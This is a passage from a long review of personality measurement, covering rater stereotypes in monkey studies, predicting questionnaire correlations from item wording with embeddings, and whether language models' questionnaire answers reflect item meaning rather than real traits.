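The most striking case is competitiveness, where the raters gave nearly the same answers to both kinds of item, but neither set of answers was related to how the monkeys behaved in the tests. The raters may have been following a shared idea of which monkeys are competitive. Or the tests may have measured the wrong thing, because the raters had known these monkeys for years and may have been thinking of quarrels that no test reproduced. The high correlations for aggression show that ratings can closely match records when both concern something conspicuous.

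Uher and Visalberghi found clearer signs of shared beliefs when they compared males with females. The sexes differed on 12 of the 20 traits in the ratings, but on only two in the recorded behaviour, aggressiveness towards other capuchins and dominance. Raters scored males about 1.3 standard deviations less anxious than females, although in the recorded behaviour males were, if anything, slightly more anxious. Raters also thought males were more curious, competitive and persistent, but the recorded behaviour did not support this. They missed a large difference in impulsiveness between younger and older monkeys. Uher and Visalberghi suggest that the raters were applying stereotypes about men and women to the monkeys.

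Like a belief about small dogs, a belief about males can make ratings of unrelated traits correlate. Suppose that curiosity and persistence are unrelated, and that the sexes don't differ in either. If raters nonetheless score males one standard deviation higher on both, each rating will correlate with sex at

*1 ÷ √(1² + 4) = .45*

in a group with equal numbers of males and females. The two ratings will then correlate with each other at .45 × .45 = .20. If all the raters share the stereotype, the subtraction in Weiss and colleagues' first analysis won't remove any of this.

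Some of the sex differences in the ratings may still have been real. The Rome group had 11 males and 16 females in this comparison. With so few monkeys, a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large, would reach statistical significance only about half the time. The small sample does not as easily explain the traits for which the records showed a sex difference in the opposite direction from the ratings, though most of those differences were also uncertain.

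Descriptions of behaviour also turned out to be ambiguous. Six of the raters wrote down what they thought each item meant. One item, "When there is food, [Name] is quickly on the spot", was supposed to measure interest in food. Some raters thought it described a greedy monkey, but others thought of a dominant, alert or fearless one. Across all the items, at least 40% of the words and phrases in the raters' answers referred to traits other than the one the researchers intended. So a rater who believes that dominant monkeys reach food first may give a high score on the food item to any monkey he thinks is dominant, even if he has never noticed how fast it gets to food.

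Uher and Visalberghi concluded from such results that factors drawn from ratings can't reflect the structure of the animals' behaviour, but their data don't establish this. They drew five factors from the ratings of all 150 monkeys, but had recorded the behaviour of too few to look for factors in it. They showed that ratings of single traits often differ from records of behaviour, but ratings can be wrong about each monkey and still give the correct pattern across the group, as in the case of the clerk who mixed up the names on the forms.

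### Weiss's replies

Weiss thinks critics are wrong to call recorded behaviour objective and ratings subjective, because observers also have to interpret behaviour when they record it. That is fair, but an observer's beliefs about monkeys are less likely to affect a measurement of how long a monkey holds an object than a rating of its character.

Weiss tested whether descriptions of behaviour are more objective than adjectives, using data that Uher and colleagues had published. The table gives the average reliability of a single rater, which is higher when raters agree more.

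| Species | Behaviour-worded items | Adjective items |
|---|---|---|
| Crab-eating macaques, first ratings | .43 | .39 |
| Crab-eating macaques, second ratings | .40 | .43 |
| Capuchins | .39 | .43 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. This is good evidence against the view that adjectives are too vague for raters to agree on. But it doesn't show that either kind of rating is accurate, because raters who share a stereotype will also agree. Weiss also acknowledges that these items were ratings, not direct observations of behaviour.

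Weiss also notes that Uher and Visalberghi based their items in the same capuchin study on what capuchins do, not on a human questionnaire. Their factors still resembled those that other researchers had found in capuchins with the questionnaire descended from King's. This makes it less likely that those factors came from the human list rather than from the monkeys. But people rated the capuchins in both cases, and the raters may have shared beliefs about them.

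Weiss's genetic evidence has a similar limit. In a study of 128 chimpanzees, genes accounted for about 60% of the variation in dominance scores. Raters' beliefs alone could not produce this result unless they followed family relationships, so the scores must contain information about the chimpanzees. But the result can't show that the traits combined in the score belong together, because a sum of unrelated traits is also heritable if each trait is.

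### Langurs in Rajasthan

In *Personality in Free-Ranging Hanuman Langur (Semnopithecus entellus) Males*, Konečná, Lhota and colleagues (2008) drew factors from recorded behaviour as well as from ratings. They studied 27 male monkeys living around a Hindu temple complex in India. Four students watched the monkeys for 341 hours, about 12.5 hours per monkey, and then rated them on 51 items adapted from the ape questionnaire.

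The ratings gave three factors, which the researchers called Agreeableness, Confidence and Extraversion. The behaviour also gave three, called Dominance, Involvement and Activity. The two sets were clearly related but didn't match one to one. Monkeys rated high on Agreeableness scored low on Dominance, and those rated high on Extraversion scored high on Activity. Those rated high on Confidence scored high on both Dominance and Involvement, and low on Activity.

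Weiss, who took part in the study, calls the correlations between the ratings and the behaviour very strong, and cites the langurs as evidence that factors from ratings are real. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds because the same four students recorded the behaviour and gave the ratings. The researchers kept the terms of the recording scheme out of the questionnaire's definitions, which should have made the two more independent. But a student who came to think of one monkey as a bully could still have seen it make more threats and rated it low on gentleness.

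How Konečná and colleagues summarised the behaviour matters even more. In a pilot study they had used simple rates, such as threats per hour, and found no factors that resembled personality. The rates were correlated because some behaviours regularly follow others. The researchers therefore calculated 36 indices, which they chose partly to parallel the questionnaire items. For example, they compared how often a monkey approached others with how often others approached it, and proposed this as a counterpart to "popular".

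Such indices make sense because a monkey that others often approach may well be popular, whereas its total number of approaches is a poor guide to popularity. But using them means that ideas about personality helped shape the behavioural record that was supposed to test those ideas. Indices that share some counts may also correlate for arithmetical reasons alone. And with 36 indices and only 27 monkeys, the factors could easily have been different in another troop.

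Konečná and colleagues would also have needed ratings of similarity in meaning for 1,275 pairs of items to complete D'Andrade and Shweder's three tables. People who had never seen a langur could have supplied these ratings, which would have shown how much of Agreeableness, Confidence and Extraversion the students could have produced from the words alone.

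## Predicting people's questionnaire correlations from item wording, 2014–2026

Since 2014 researchers have used computers to compare the wording of questionnaire items and predict how people's answers will correlate. D'Andrade and Shweder relied on people to judge how similar items were, but a computer can now compare all 1,275 pairs in a set of 51 items in seconds. The people in these studies rated themselves, their bosses or others they knew, and nobody coded anyone's behaviour. The research therefore provides two of D'Andrade and Shweder's three tables, for ratings and for meanings, but not the one for behaviour.

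### How a computer compares two sentences

An early method, latent semantic analysis, counts how often each word occurs in each of many thousands of texts. It then condenses the counts into a few hundred numbers per word, so that words from similar texts get similar numbers even if they never appear together. In *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014), for example, "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" get a similarity of .80 with no words in common. "The radius of spheres" and "the music of spheres" get only .01, although most of their words are the same.

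Newer methods use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text. Developers train the model on pairs of texts so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them when each list is treated as a direction in space. It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

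Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers with no simple interpretation. But suppose a model used only three, measuring how much a word relates to feelings, how much it relates to time, and how favourable it is.

| Word | Feelings | Time | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| anxious | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| punctual | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Each list has a length of √10, so the cosines are

*calm and anxious = (3 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 1 × −1) ÷ (√10 × √10) = 8 ÷ 10 = .80*

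*calm and punctual = (3 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 1) ÷ (√10 × √10) = 1 ÷ 10 = .10*

"Calm" and "anxious" come out as similar because both describe feelings, and only one number in three reflects that they are opposites. Real models also represent opposites as similar, because they learn from how people use words and people use opposites in similar contexts. For example, either word could complete "She felt … before the exam".

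This makes reverse-keyed items hard to handle. People who agree with "I am the life of the party" tend to disagree with "I don't talk a lot", so the answers correlate negatively. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) compared the wording of a 50-item Big Five questionnaire with the answers of 874,434 people. In their model, these two items had a cosine of .63, and none of the 1,225 pairs had a cosine below .39.

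| Kind of item pair | Number of pairs | Average cosine | Average correlation of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, keyed alike | 115 | .71 | .39 |
| Same trait, keyed in opposite directions | 110 | .58 | −.34 |
| Different traits | 1,000 | .57 | .02 |

The model treated items that contradict each other much like items about unrelated traits. Across all 1,225 item pairs, the cosines correlated at .46 with the correlations among the answers, so they accounted for about 21% of the variation in those correlations.

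Before analysing a questionnaire, researchers normally reverse the answers to reverse-keyed items. Multiplying all the numbers in an embedding by −1 does not have the same effect, as the three-number example shows. Reversing "anxious" should give something like "calm", which would mean changing only the third number. Changing all three gives (−3, 0, 1), whose cosine with "calm" is −.80, although people's answers to "calm" and their reversed answers to "anxious" would correlate positively. When Yanitski and Westbury flipped their embeddings like this, the match with the reversed answers fell from .43 to .14.

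### Answers that follow from other answers

According to Arnulf and colleagues' semantic theory of survey response, answers correlate largely because of what the items mean. Someone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, and an employee who says he likes working here will probably say he doesn't want to quit. *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, a later paper on the theory, makes clear that it concerns how answers relate to each other, not how high or low they are. For example, nobody can learn from a survey's wording whether employees like their jobs.

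Arnulf and colleagues tested the theory on four groups of people in Norway. They computed similarities between the items' wordings with latent semantic analysis of newspapers, the business press and press releases, and with a second method based on a dictionary of word relations. The table gives the share of variation in the correlations among answers that these similarities explained.

| Respondents | Subject of the items | Wording alone | Wording and scale membership |
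|---|---|---|---|
| 1,649 people at a financial company | Leadership | 79% | 86% |
| 255 people at a research agency | Leadership, motivation, results of work | 53% | 68% |
| 981 people in the armed forces | Leadership, job satisfaction, results of work | 47% | 87% |
| 5,332 business students | Big Five personality traits | 0.4% | – |

In the last column, the researchers also took into account which scale each item belongs to. A scale is a group of items meant to measure the same thing. They stress that this model reproduced the average correlations between scales exactly, but any model that can set a separate level for each combination of scales will do this, even if the wording of the items is irrelevant.

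The 79% figure also relied on minus signs that the researchers supplied themselves, because the algorithms could not recognise opposites. Of the leadership questionnaire's 990 pairs of items, 264 correlated negatively. Two of the scales describe passive or absent leaders, and the researchers made the similarity negative whenever an item from one of these was paired with an item from any other scale. This correctly identified 255 of the 264 negative pairs.

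Correctly predicting whether each correlation is positive or negative can account for most of the variation among them. If a quarter of the correlations averaged −.3 and the others averaged .5, with a standard deviation of .15 within each group, knowing only which group a pair of items belongs to would explain 84% of the variation. These numbers are invented, but the averages are not far from those that Arnulf and colleagues found between leadership items and items about a leader's results.

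The 79% overstates how much the computed similarities could explain by themselves, because people had to supply the signs. It is still fair to attribute the signs to the meanings of the items, since any reader can see that a manager who is never available is unlikely to be leading well.

For the personality questionnaire, wording explained almost nothing. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this, because test developers often choose personality items that cover a wide range of behaviour and avoid near-synonyms. The method may also have been too crude to detect the effect of wording. Yanitski and Westbury's 21% came from a different Big Five questionnaire and different people, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but their result makes it unlikely that answers about personality have almost nothing to do with wording.

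Similarity in meaning also depends on the texts used to measure it. Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018), in *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, found that business journalism best predicted answers about leadership, press releases best predicted answers about an organisation's results, and ordinary newspapers best predicted answers about motivation. People who write about different things seem to connect words differently, so there may be no single correct measure of similarity in meaning to compare with the answers.

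### Trait words and the company they keep

Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, studied the trait adjectives from which psychologists had derived the Big Five. They put each of 435 adjectives into a sentence with two blanks, such as "Those close to me say I have a … … and kind personality". A language model represented the blanks as a list of 1,024 numbers that reflected which words were likely to fill them. Two adjectives got similar lists if similar words were likely to come before them.

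This method handles opposites better than comparing the adjectives directly does, probably because people seldom describe someone as "cruel and kind". For example, "excitable" and "restrained" ended up at opposite ends of one factor. But the lists also reflect more than similarity in meaning. If writers often call people "warm and funny", the model may connect the two words even though they mean different things. The writers may have known many people who were both, or may only have believed that warm people are funny.

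Cutler and Condon compared the model's correlations with those from 899 sets of people's ratings of themselves or others. The first three factors matched well, with congruences of .89, .79 and .79, and resembled Agreeableness, Extraversion and Conscientiousness. Neuroticism and Openness hardly appeared. They had tried numerous models and sentences before choosing these. When they later varied both, the first three factors appeared with most of the sentences and with the larger models, but several smaller or specialised models reproduced only the first.

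They also report that about 96% of the statistically significant correlations among the ratings had the same sign in the model's data. This appears to be a slip, because the 4.5% that disagreed is a share of all 94,395 pairs, including those without significant correlations. Most of the correlations were so small that fewer than half of the pairs can have had significant ones. The true agreement was therefore at most about 91%, which is still high.

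### Training on contradictions and on answers

Hommel and Arslan (2025), whose work Yanitski and Westbury describe, tried to train an embedding model to recognise opposites. They retrained it first on about 570,000 pairs of sentences that people had labelled according to whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and then on correlations between people's answers to survey items. In a preregistered study, they tested the model on new items. After adjustment for sampling error, its predictions correlated at .59 with the observed correlations between single items and at .84 with those between whole scales.

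The new items matter because a model may have memorised old ones. Yanitski and Westbury used 50 items that websites list by trait, and their embedding model may have learned from such lists which items go together. They point out that the model mixed up many of the Extraversion and Agreeableness items, which it would not have done if it had simply copied the lists.

Whole scales are probably easier to predict because averaging across items partly cancels out the errors about single items. However, Hommel and Arslan also had to specify which items were reverse-keyed for these predictions.

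Their result is strong evidence that one can predict correlations from wording, but weaker evidence that people's answers follow the meanings of the items. The model had learned from people's answers, so it could have learned that people who worry a lot also sleep badly, as a doctor does from patients. The wording would then only have helped it recognise that a new item was about sleep.

Unlike an embedding model, which processes each item separately, a cross-encoder processes two items together, which ought to help it detect how they are related. Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, tested twelve cross-encoders against the answers of 502 German speakers to a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire about personality disorders. They averaged the similarities and the correlations between items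 for each of the 30 combinations of a Big Five trait with a personality disorder problem area. Higher similarity went with stronger correlations for all twelve models, and the relationship was statistically significant for eight. The best model explained 33% of the variation in the average correlations using the German wording and 37% using an English version of the same items.

Cross-encoders did not consistently outperform embedding models built on the same base. In one comparison, the cross-encoder explained less than 1% of the variation in each language, while the embedding model explained 28% for German items and 49% for English ones.

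Kainz and colleagues avoided the problem of opposites by ignoring whether correlations were positive or negative. Extraversion and detachment correlated negatively in their data, but a model that rated "sociable" and "withdrawn" as similar would still have counted as correctly predicting a strong relationship. Their cross-encoders were trained to rate similarity or to match texts to search queries. Yanitski and Westbury tried one trained to detect contradictions. It gave "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" a score of −1.00, and across all the pairs its scores correlated at .56 with the correlations among answers, compared with .46 for the embeddings. They didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a model's training task matters more than whether it reads both items together.

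### Why 1,225 pairs are not 1,225 observations

Each of the 50 items in Yanitski and Westbury's questionnaire appears in 49 pairs, so if many respondents misunderstand one item, all 49 of its correlations may be wrong. The usual formulas assume that the pairs are independent, and for a correlation of .46 across 1,225 pairs they would give a 95% interval from about .41 to .50. Yanitski and Westbury instead drew 50 items at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculated the correlation. They did this 1,000 times and got a wider interval, from .34 to .58.

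A permutation test deals with the same problem when researchers want to know whether two tables match better than they would by chance. The researcher shuffles the item names in only one table. Each item's whole row and column move together, so every shuffled table keeps the internal connections of the original. The researcher then counts how often a shuffled table matches the other table as well as the original did.

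The invented table of "punctual", "reliable", "talkative" and "sociable" from the beginning is small enough to try every order of the items. The ratings correlated at .96 with similarity in meaning across the six pairs. If the pairs were independent, the probability of a match at least this good by chance would be about .001. But four items can be arranged in only 24 ways. The original order gives the best match, so the permutation test gives a probability of 1/24, or about .04, which is weak evidence but the lowest value possible with four items.

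With more items there are too many orders to try, so researchers use a random sample. If they shuffle the names *B* times, the probability is

*p = (1 + number of shuffles that match at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)*

With 5,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5,001, or about .0002. A low value means that shuffling the item names at random would rarely produce so close a match, but it does not explain why the tables match.

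### Shared words and shared meaning

Two items can have similar wording without being close in meaning. Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, warn that embeddings often mix style with substance. A likely example is one of Yanitski and Westbury's factors, which consisted of ten reverse-keyed items from four traits, including "I am not really interested in others" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas". The model seems to have grouped them partly because they all describe what a person lacks or doesn't do.

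Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, tried to separate wording from meaning in a 38-item questionnaire about industrial parks. Its authors had written the items in nine groups, each about one construct, meaning the quality that the items were supposed to measure. The researchers calculated how much more similar items were within groups than between them:

*contrast = (average similarity within groups − average similarity between groups) ÷ standard deviation of all similarities*

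If the averages were .70 and .60 and the standard deviation was .10, the contrast would be 1. With ordinary embeddings it was 1.06. Feng and colleagues recalculated it in several ways, and each result was better than chance when tested against 5,000 shuffles of the group labels.

| Similarity used | Share of the original contrast |
|---|---|
| Predicted only from surface features, such as shared words and length | 82.9% |
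| Embeddings, with the surface features statistically removed | 63.3% |
| Embeddings of paraphrases | 83.7% |

The 82.9% figure compares two measures of the text and does not use people's answers. After the researchers removed the surface features, 63.3% of the contrast remained, so the figure does not leave only 17.1% for meaning. Wording and meaning overlap because items about the same subject use some of the same words. Two questions about recycling will probably both contain the word "recycling", and researchers cannot determine statistically whether that counts as shared wording or shared meaning.

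Paraphrasing is a better way to separate the two. Feng and colleagues had a language model rewrite each item 30 times without the questionnaire's stock phrases, then averaged the embeddings. The overall contrast changed little, but the effect varied widely between constructs. One construct kept only 23.9% of its contrast, so its items had seemed to belong together mainly because of their phrasing. Another's contrast rose to 135.1% of its original value. The researchers think paraphrasing had removed phrases that items from different constructs shared.

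Another possible reason is that the paraphrases replaced one kind of shared wording with another. The model that wrote them may tend to use the same few words whenever it rewrites an item on a certain subject, and it belongs to the same family as the model that compared them. Paraphrases written by several people would be a useful check.

In a later step, Feng and colleagues used the paraphrases as a starting point for estimating how strongly people's answers to each item reflect its construct. With 50 respondents, the estimates were as precise as those from 70 to 82 respondents without this starting point. They were also more accurate in two large public surveys. The text therefore seems to help predict answers, but the starting point also used the authors' own grouping of the items, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the text.

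### Two ways to read a successful prediction

One reading is that people answer according to meaning alone, which is close to what D'Andrade and Shweder thought about ratings from memory.

The other reading is that language reflects which traits really go together. If talkative people are usually sociable, writers will often describe the same person as both, and a model trained on their texts will place the two words close together. The wording would then predict the answers because both reflect what people are like. Cutler and Condon are closer to this view. They see the match between ratings and language as support for studying personality through trait words, and they distinguish their position from D'Andrade and Shweder's.

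A high correlation between the two tables fits both readings, so telling them apart requires pairs of items for which they predict different results. Items that are close in meaning but whose answers don't correlate would be strong evidence against the first reading. "I feel comfortable around people" and "I make people feel at ease" are a possible case. Yanitski and Westbury's model put them on the same factor, but people's answers put the first with Extraversion and the second with Agreeableness. This is only a weak version of the test, because items on different factors can still correlate. People should also confirm that the two items in a pair are close in meaning, since a model may have matched them for their style.

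In the opposite case, two items differ widely in meaning but their answers correlate. Yanitski and Westbury describe a 2026 study by Kojima and colleagues of 145 psychiatric symptoms. Insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording, plausibly because they share bodily causes. Meaning alone can't explain this result, but it is also a problem for the second reading, because if these symptoms really do occur together, language did not contain that fact in a form the model could use.

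Comparing groups of people would also help, because an embedding model gives each pair of items the same similarity no matter who answers them. If "punctual" and "returns what he borrows" correlate in one office but not in another, and people in both offices understand the words the same way, then the answers depend on something besides meaning.

These comparisons cannot show that language records how people behave, because respondents may share the mistaken beliefs of the people who wrote the texts. To show that, the similarities would have to predict correlations among coded behaviours, including behaviours whose descriptions are not near-synonyms. The older evidence is mixed, with behaviour following meaning much more closely in Semin and Krahé's few pairs than in Shweder and D'Andrade's seven studies. Researchers could easily use computed similarities to repeat the comparison with hundreds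 of pairs if they had reliable records of enough behaviours in the same people.

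## Whether language models' answers follow the wording of the items, 2022–2026

Language models can also fill in personality questionnaires. In 2022, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg gave a 60-item questionnaire to GPT-3, one of several early attempts that Zheng, Wang and colleagues list in *LMLPA* (2024). A person who rates himself as talkative has heard himself talk, but a model given the same item in a new conversation has no record of its earlier conversations and can rely only on what it learned in training, mostly from text. If ratings ever follow the meanings of words alone, they should do so in a model's answers.

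### Where the variation comes from

A typical prompt contains the questionnaire's instructions, a numbered scale and a single item, and asks for one number in reply. Many researchers send each item in a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answers. The questionnaire then yields one row of numbers, which isn't enough to calculate correlations between items. To get more rows, a researcher can repeat the questionnaire, use other models or assign the model different personas.

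Repeating the questionnaire doesn't help much. With the temperature setting at zero, a model always picks the most probable answer, so the repeats are nearly identical. At higher temperatures, the answers vary at random. But if each item is asked in its own conversation, a chance 5 for "talkative" can't affect the answer for "sociable", so the two should be uncorrelated across repeats however similar the words are. If the items share a conversation, the model can match new answers to earlier ones, and related items may correlate for that reason alone.

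When a study tests many models, each model counts as one respondent. This is the natural way to find out whether models differ from one another as people do. But the number of models is limited, and those from the same company may share much of their training.

A persona is a short description of a person, with an instruction to answer as that person would. Personas are easy to produce, so a researcher can collect thousands of sets of answers from one model. Discover Magazine's *How to Measure The Personality of Your AI System* gives the example of someone who likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. Correlations across personas describe how the characters differ, which may be unrelated to how the model behaves without a persona.

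### Four personas and four items

Here are invented answers from one model to four items, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Persona | I talk a lot | I enjoy parties | I keep my desk tidy | I plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing and organised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Outgoing and disorganised | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Shy and organised | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Shy and disorganised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Talking correlates perfectly with parties and tidiness with planning, while every other correlation is zero. A factor analysis would find two factors, which a psychologist might call Extraversion and Conscientiousness. Yet the model could produce this result from the meanings of "outgoing" and "organised" alone. Without the two middle personas, all four items would correlate perfectly and form one factor, so the persona descriptions determine even the number of factors. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large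 Language Models?* (2025) raises the same concern about real studies, whose results may depend on the personas chosen.

*COMPASS 2.0* (2026) contains a more general version of the argument, about programs that score people's speech by how closely its embedding matches each questionnaire item. If the embeddings of the speech vary equally in every direction, the correlation between two items' scores is exactly the items' similarity. One can check this on paper. Draw "I talk a lot" as an arrow pointing east and "I enjoy parties" as an arrow 30° north of it. Then draw four speakers as arrows pointing east, north, west and south, and score each speaker on each item by the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

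*I talk a lot: 1, 0, −1, 0*

*I enjoy parties: .87, .50, −.87, −.50*

These scores correlate at .87, the cosine of 30°, even though nobody has measured whether talkative speakers go to parties. A chatbot answering as a persona doesn't literally work this way, but it could produce much the same result.

The description of the person who likes ravioli differs in that it contains no trait words. To rate that person as kind, a model has to connect kindness with working in an animal shelter. That connection, which may be true, is closer to an implicit personality theory than to a dictionary definition.

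Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had several models answer Big Five questionnaires as particular real people. On one questionnaire, Gemma-4-31B-it's answers formed the five expected clusters of items in every condition, even when the researchers gave it only demographic details or only the task. In those two conditions, however, the models' answers matched the real people's less well. A model can therefore produce the expected structure with very little information about the individuals.

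Three other models produced the five clusters less consistently. No model matched people in how strongly the items were related to their clusters. The strength differed significantly for more than half of the items, and it was often greater in the simulated answers. One would expect this if the models were relying on the items' meanings, since some real people talk a lot but hate parties.

### Reliable scales and missing factors

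The best-known evidence that models' answers form proper scales comes from Serapio-García and colleagues (2025), who tested 18 models in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They found that a chatbot's personality can be tested reliably, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*. But *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* reports that a 2023 study, evidently the earlier version of the 2025 paper, found high reliability and validity for only 8 of 18 models.

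That version, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), explains the criteria. Answers to items on the same scale had to correlate with one another. Each scale also had to correlate with the scale of the same name in a second questionnaire, and this correlation had to exceed its correlations with differently named scales by at least .40 on average.

The four invented personas would easily meet these criteria. If the second questionnaire had items about being sociable and being orderly, each scale would correlate at 1 with its counterpart and at 0 with the other, a difference of 1. The criteria are useful for testing whether a model can keep to an assigned character, but they can't show whether the items correlate for any reason besides their meaning.

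*Challenging the validity of personality tests for large language models* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion. It found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. When prompts steered the models towards particular personality types, the answers did not separate into five independent factors as people's do. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review, reports that factor models based on people's answers fit language models' answers poorly, citing later work by Sühr's group and a separate study by Peereboom and colleagues.

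Both sets of findings can be right. A scale is reliable if its items correlate with each other, even if they also correlate with items on other scales. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) found that models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism correlated at .97, higher than in people. Both scales may be very reliable, but with a correlation that high they hardly measure separate traits.

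The missing factors are also a problem for the idea that models answer only from the meaning of the items. A model that did so consistently should deny being introverted after saying it is extraverted.

### One large component across fifty models

For their main analysis in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time, without assigning personas or otherwise saying who should answer. They calculated one score per questionnaire for each model and then looked for components, which are dimensions chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible.

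The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in these scores, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. Of the 45 questionnaires, 32 correlated with the first component at above .50 in absolute value, although they covered subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty. Two models from the same company also scored far apart on this component, GPT-5.4 at 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro at −10.34.

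The 47.1% describes whole questionnaires, each represented only by its leading dimension, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of the variation among individual answers has a single source. For a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, the researchers' procedure kept 11 dimensions, whereas people's answers would suggest five. But only 39 models had answered every item, which is too few to trust the figure of 11.

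One of the 45 questionnaires asks about "gavagai", a made-up word that psychologists had used to test whether people's answers about a meaningless term would look like a proper scale. Its first factor accounted for 27.9% of the variation among the models' answers, almost the same as the 28.7% for a questionnaire on how people regulate their emotions. A strong factor is therefore not good evidence that models differ in the quality the questionnaire names. The "gavagai" factor could still come from meaning, because the other words in each sentence make sense.

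To see whether wording could explain the first component, Plisiecki and colleagues used the embeddings of the words in each of 1,324 items to predict the item's correlation with the component. The predictions correlated at only .26 with the actual values, so wording accounted for about 7% of the variation. This figure is slightly too high because they fitted and tested the predictions on the same items. Items about dizziness, nausea and grief tended to have higher correlations with the component, while items with words to do with organisations and hospitality tended to have lower ones.

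The 7% may understate the role of meaning. The method averages the embeddings of single words, so it can't distinguish "I am calm, not anxious" from "I am anxious, not calm". The direction of the answer scales may be a bigger problem. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, which measure sensitivity to reward and punishment. In the standard form of these scales, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, agreement with "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit" was recorded as a low number, and agreement with a similar sentence in another questionnaire as a high one. Predictions from wording would then have been bound to fail for many items.

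Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis also rated items for properties such as how pleasant they are and how good agreeing with them would make someone look. Six of these properties together explained 22.1% of the variation across 289 items, and two mattered independently of the others. Models high on the component agreed more with statements about inner life and, even more clearly, with statements that make a person look bad. The students' ratings therefore explained more of the variation than the word embeddings did, though across a smaller set of items.

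### Asking for a typical human

In another condition, the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human would, and not as an AI. The variance between the models' answers to an item then fell by about 61%. In a third condition, the researchers asked the models to answer as themselves, using whatever in them corresponded most closely to the human experience. This raised the variance by about 20%.

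Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that models differ in how readily they attribute experiences to themselves, but that this difference stops mattering when they describe somebody else. To support this, they gave each model a new score that put most weight on the items where disagreement had fallen furthest. This score correlated at .86 with the first component. Both measures use the same original answers, so some agreement was likely.

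A simpler reason for the fall in disagreement is that the models were all describing the same typical human. Similarly, fifty people will disagree more about their own height than about the average height. This can't be the whole explanation, because disagreement fell much further for some items than for others, and ranking the items by how far it fell gave moderately similar results in different halves of the models. A reluctance to claim experiences can't be the whole explanation either, because the items where disagreement fell furthest include being persistent and caring about how one dresses, as well as hearing an inner voice.

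### Items that name what they measure

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, calculated the average cosine similarity between items meant to measure the same construct, and between items meant to measure different ones. Two of their questionnaires cover the Big Five and two cover values such as security and tradition. For comparison, they used possible replies to everyday requests and personal dilemmas. Earlier research had used people's ratings to link these replies to the same traits and values.

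| Texts compared | Same construct | Different constructs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, 40 items | .564 | .432 | .132 |
| Values, 21 items | .573 | .427 | .147 |
| Big Five, 44 items | .424 | .328 | .096 |
| Big Five, 10 items | .413 | .341 | .072 |
| Everyday replies, by value | .106 | .107 | −.001 |
| Everyday replies, by trait | .110 | .106 | .004 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.) Four other embedding models gave gaps of different sizes, but with all four, questionnaire items about one construct resembled each other and everyday replies expressing one construct did not.

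The models' answers had a matching pattern. On the longer Big Five questionnaire, the construct an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's scores across items, compared with about 9% when the researchers shuffled the construct labels. The researchers scored the everyday replies by the probability that the model would write each one, and the construct explained no more of the variation in these scores than expected by chance.

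This structure differs from the kind D'Andrade and Shweder studied. A single model gives similar numbers to items about the same trait, as it would if it gave 5 to every agreeable item and 2 to every anxious one. That doesn't show which items rise and fall together across models. The everyday replies also differ from questionnaire items in length and subject, and the researchers scored them by another method, so the contrast alone can't show that similar wording causes similar answers.

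Song and colleagues therefore rewrote the items to make the construct less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five questionnaire, the share that the construct explained fell in all eight models, from an average of 49% to 24%. On the 40-item values questionnaire, it fell only from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance.

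This is the best evidence so far that the wording of items makes models' answers look organised, but the rewriting changed more than how obvious the trait was. For example, someone who keeps talking after everyone else has run out of things to say sounds more tiring than someone who is talkative. A model that tends to give flattering answers would score the two versions differently, even if it identified both as extraversion. The new items are also narrower, and people might answer them less consistently too, but the researchers didn't give them to people.

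They also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. For the original values items, the share of variation explained by the construct rose in all four models, from an average of 42% to 61%. For the rewritten items, the average hardly changed. With four models, this result is only suggestive, and the Big Five items showed no consistent pattern. If the result holds up, knowing the language isn't enough to explain why the answers line up with the constructs, because the models knew the language before tuning.

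### Agreeing with everything

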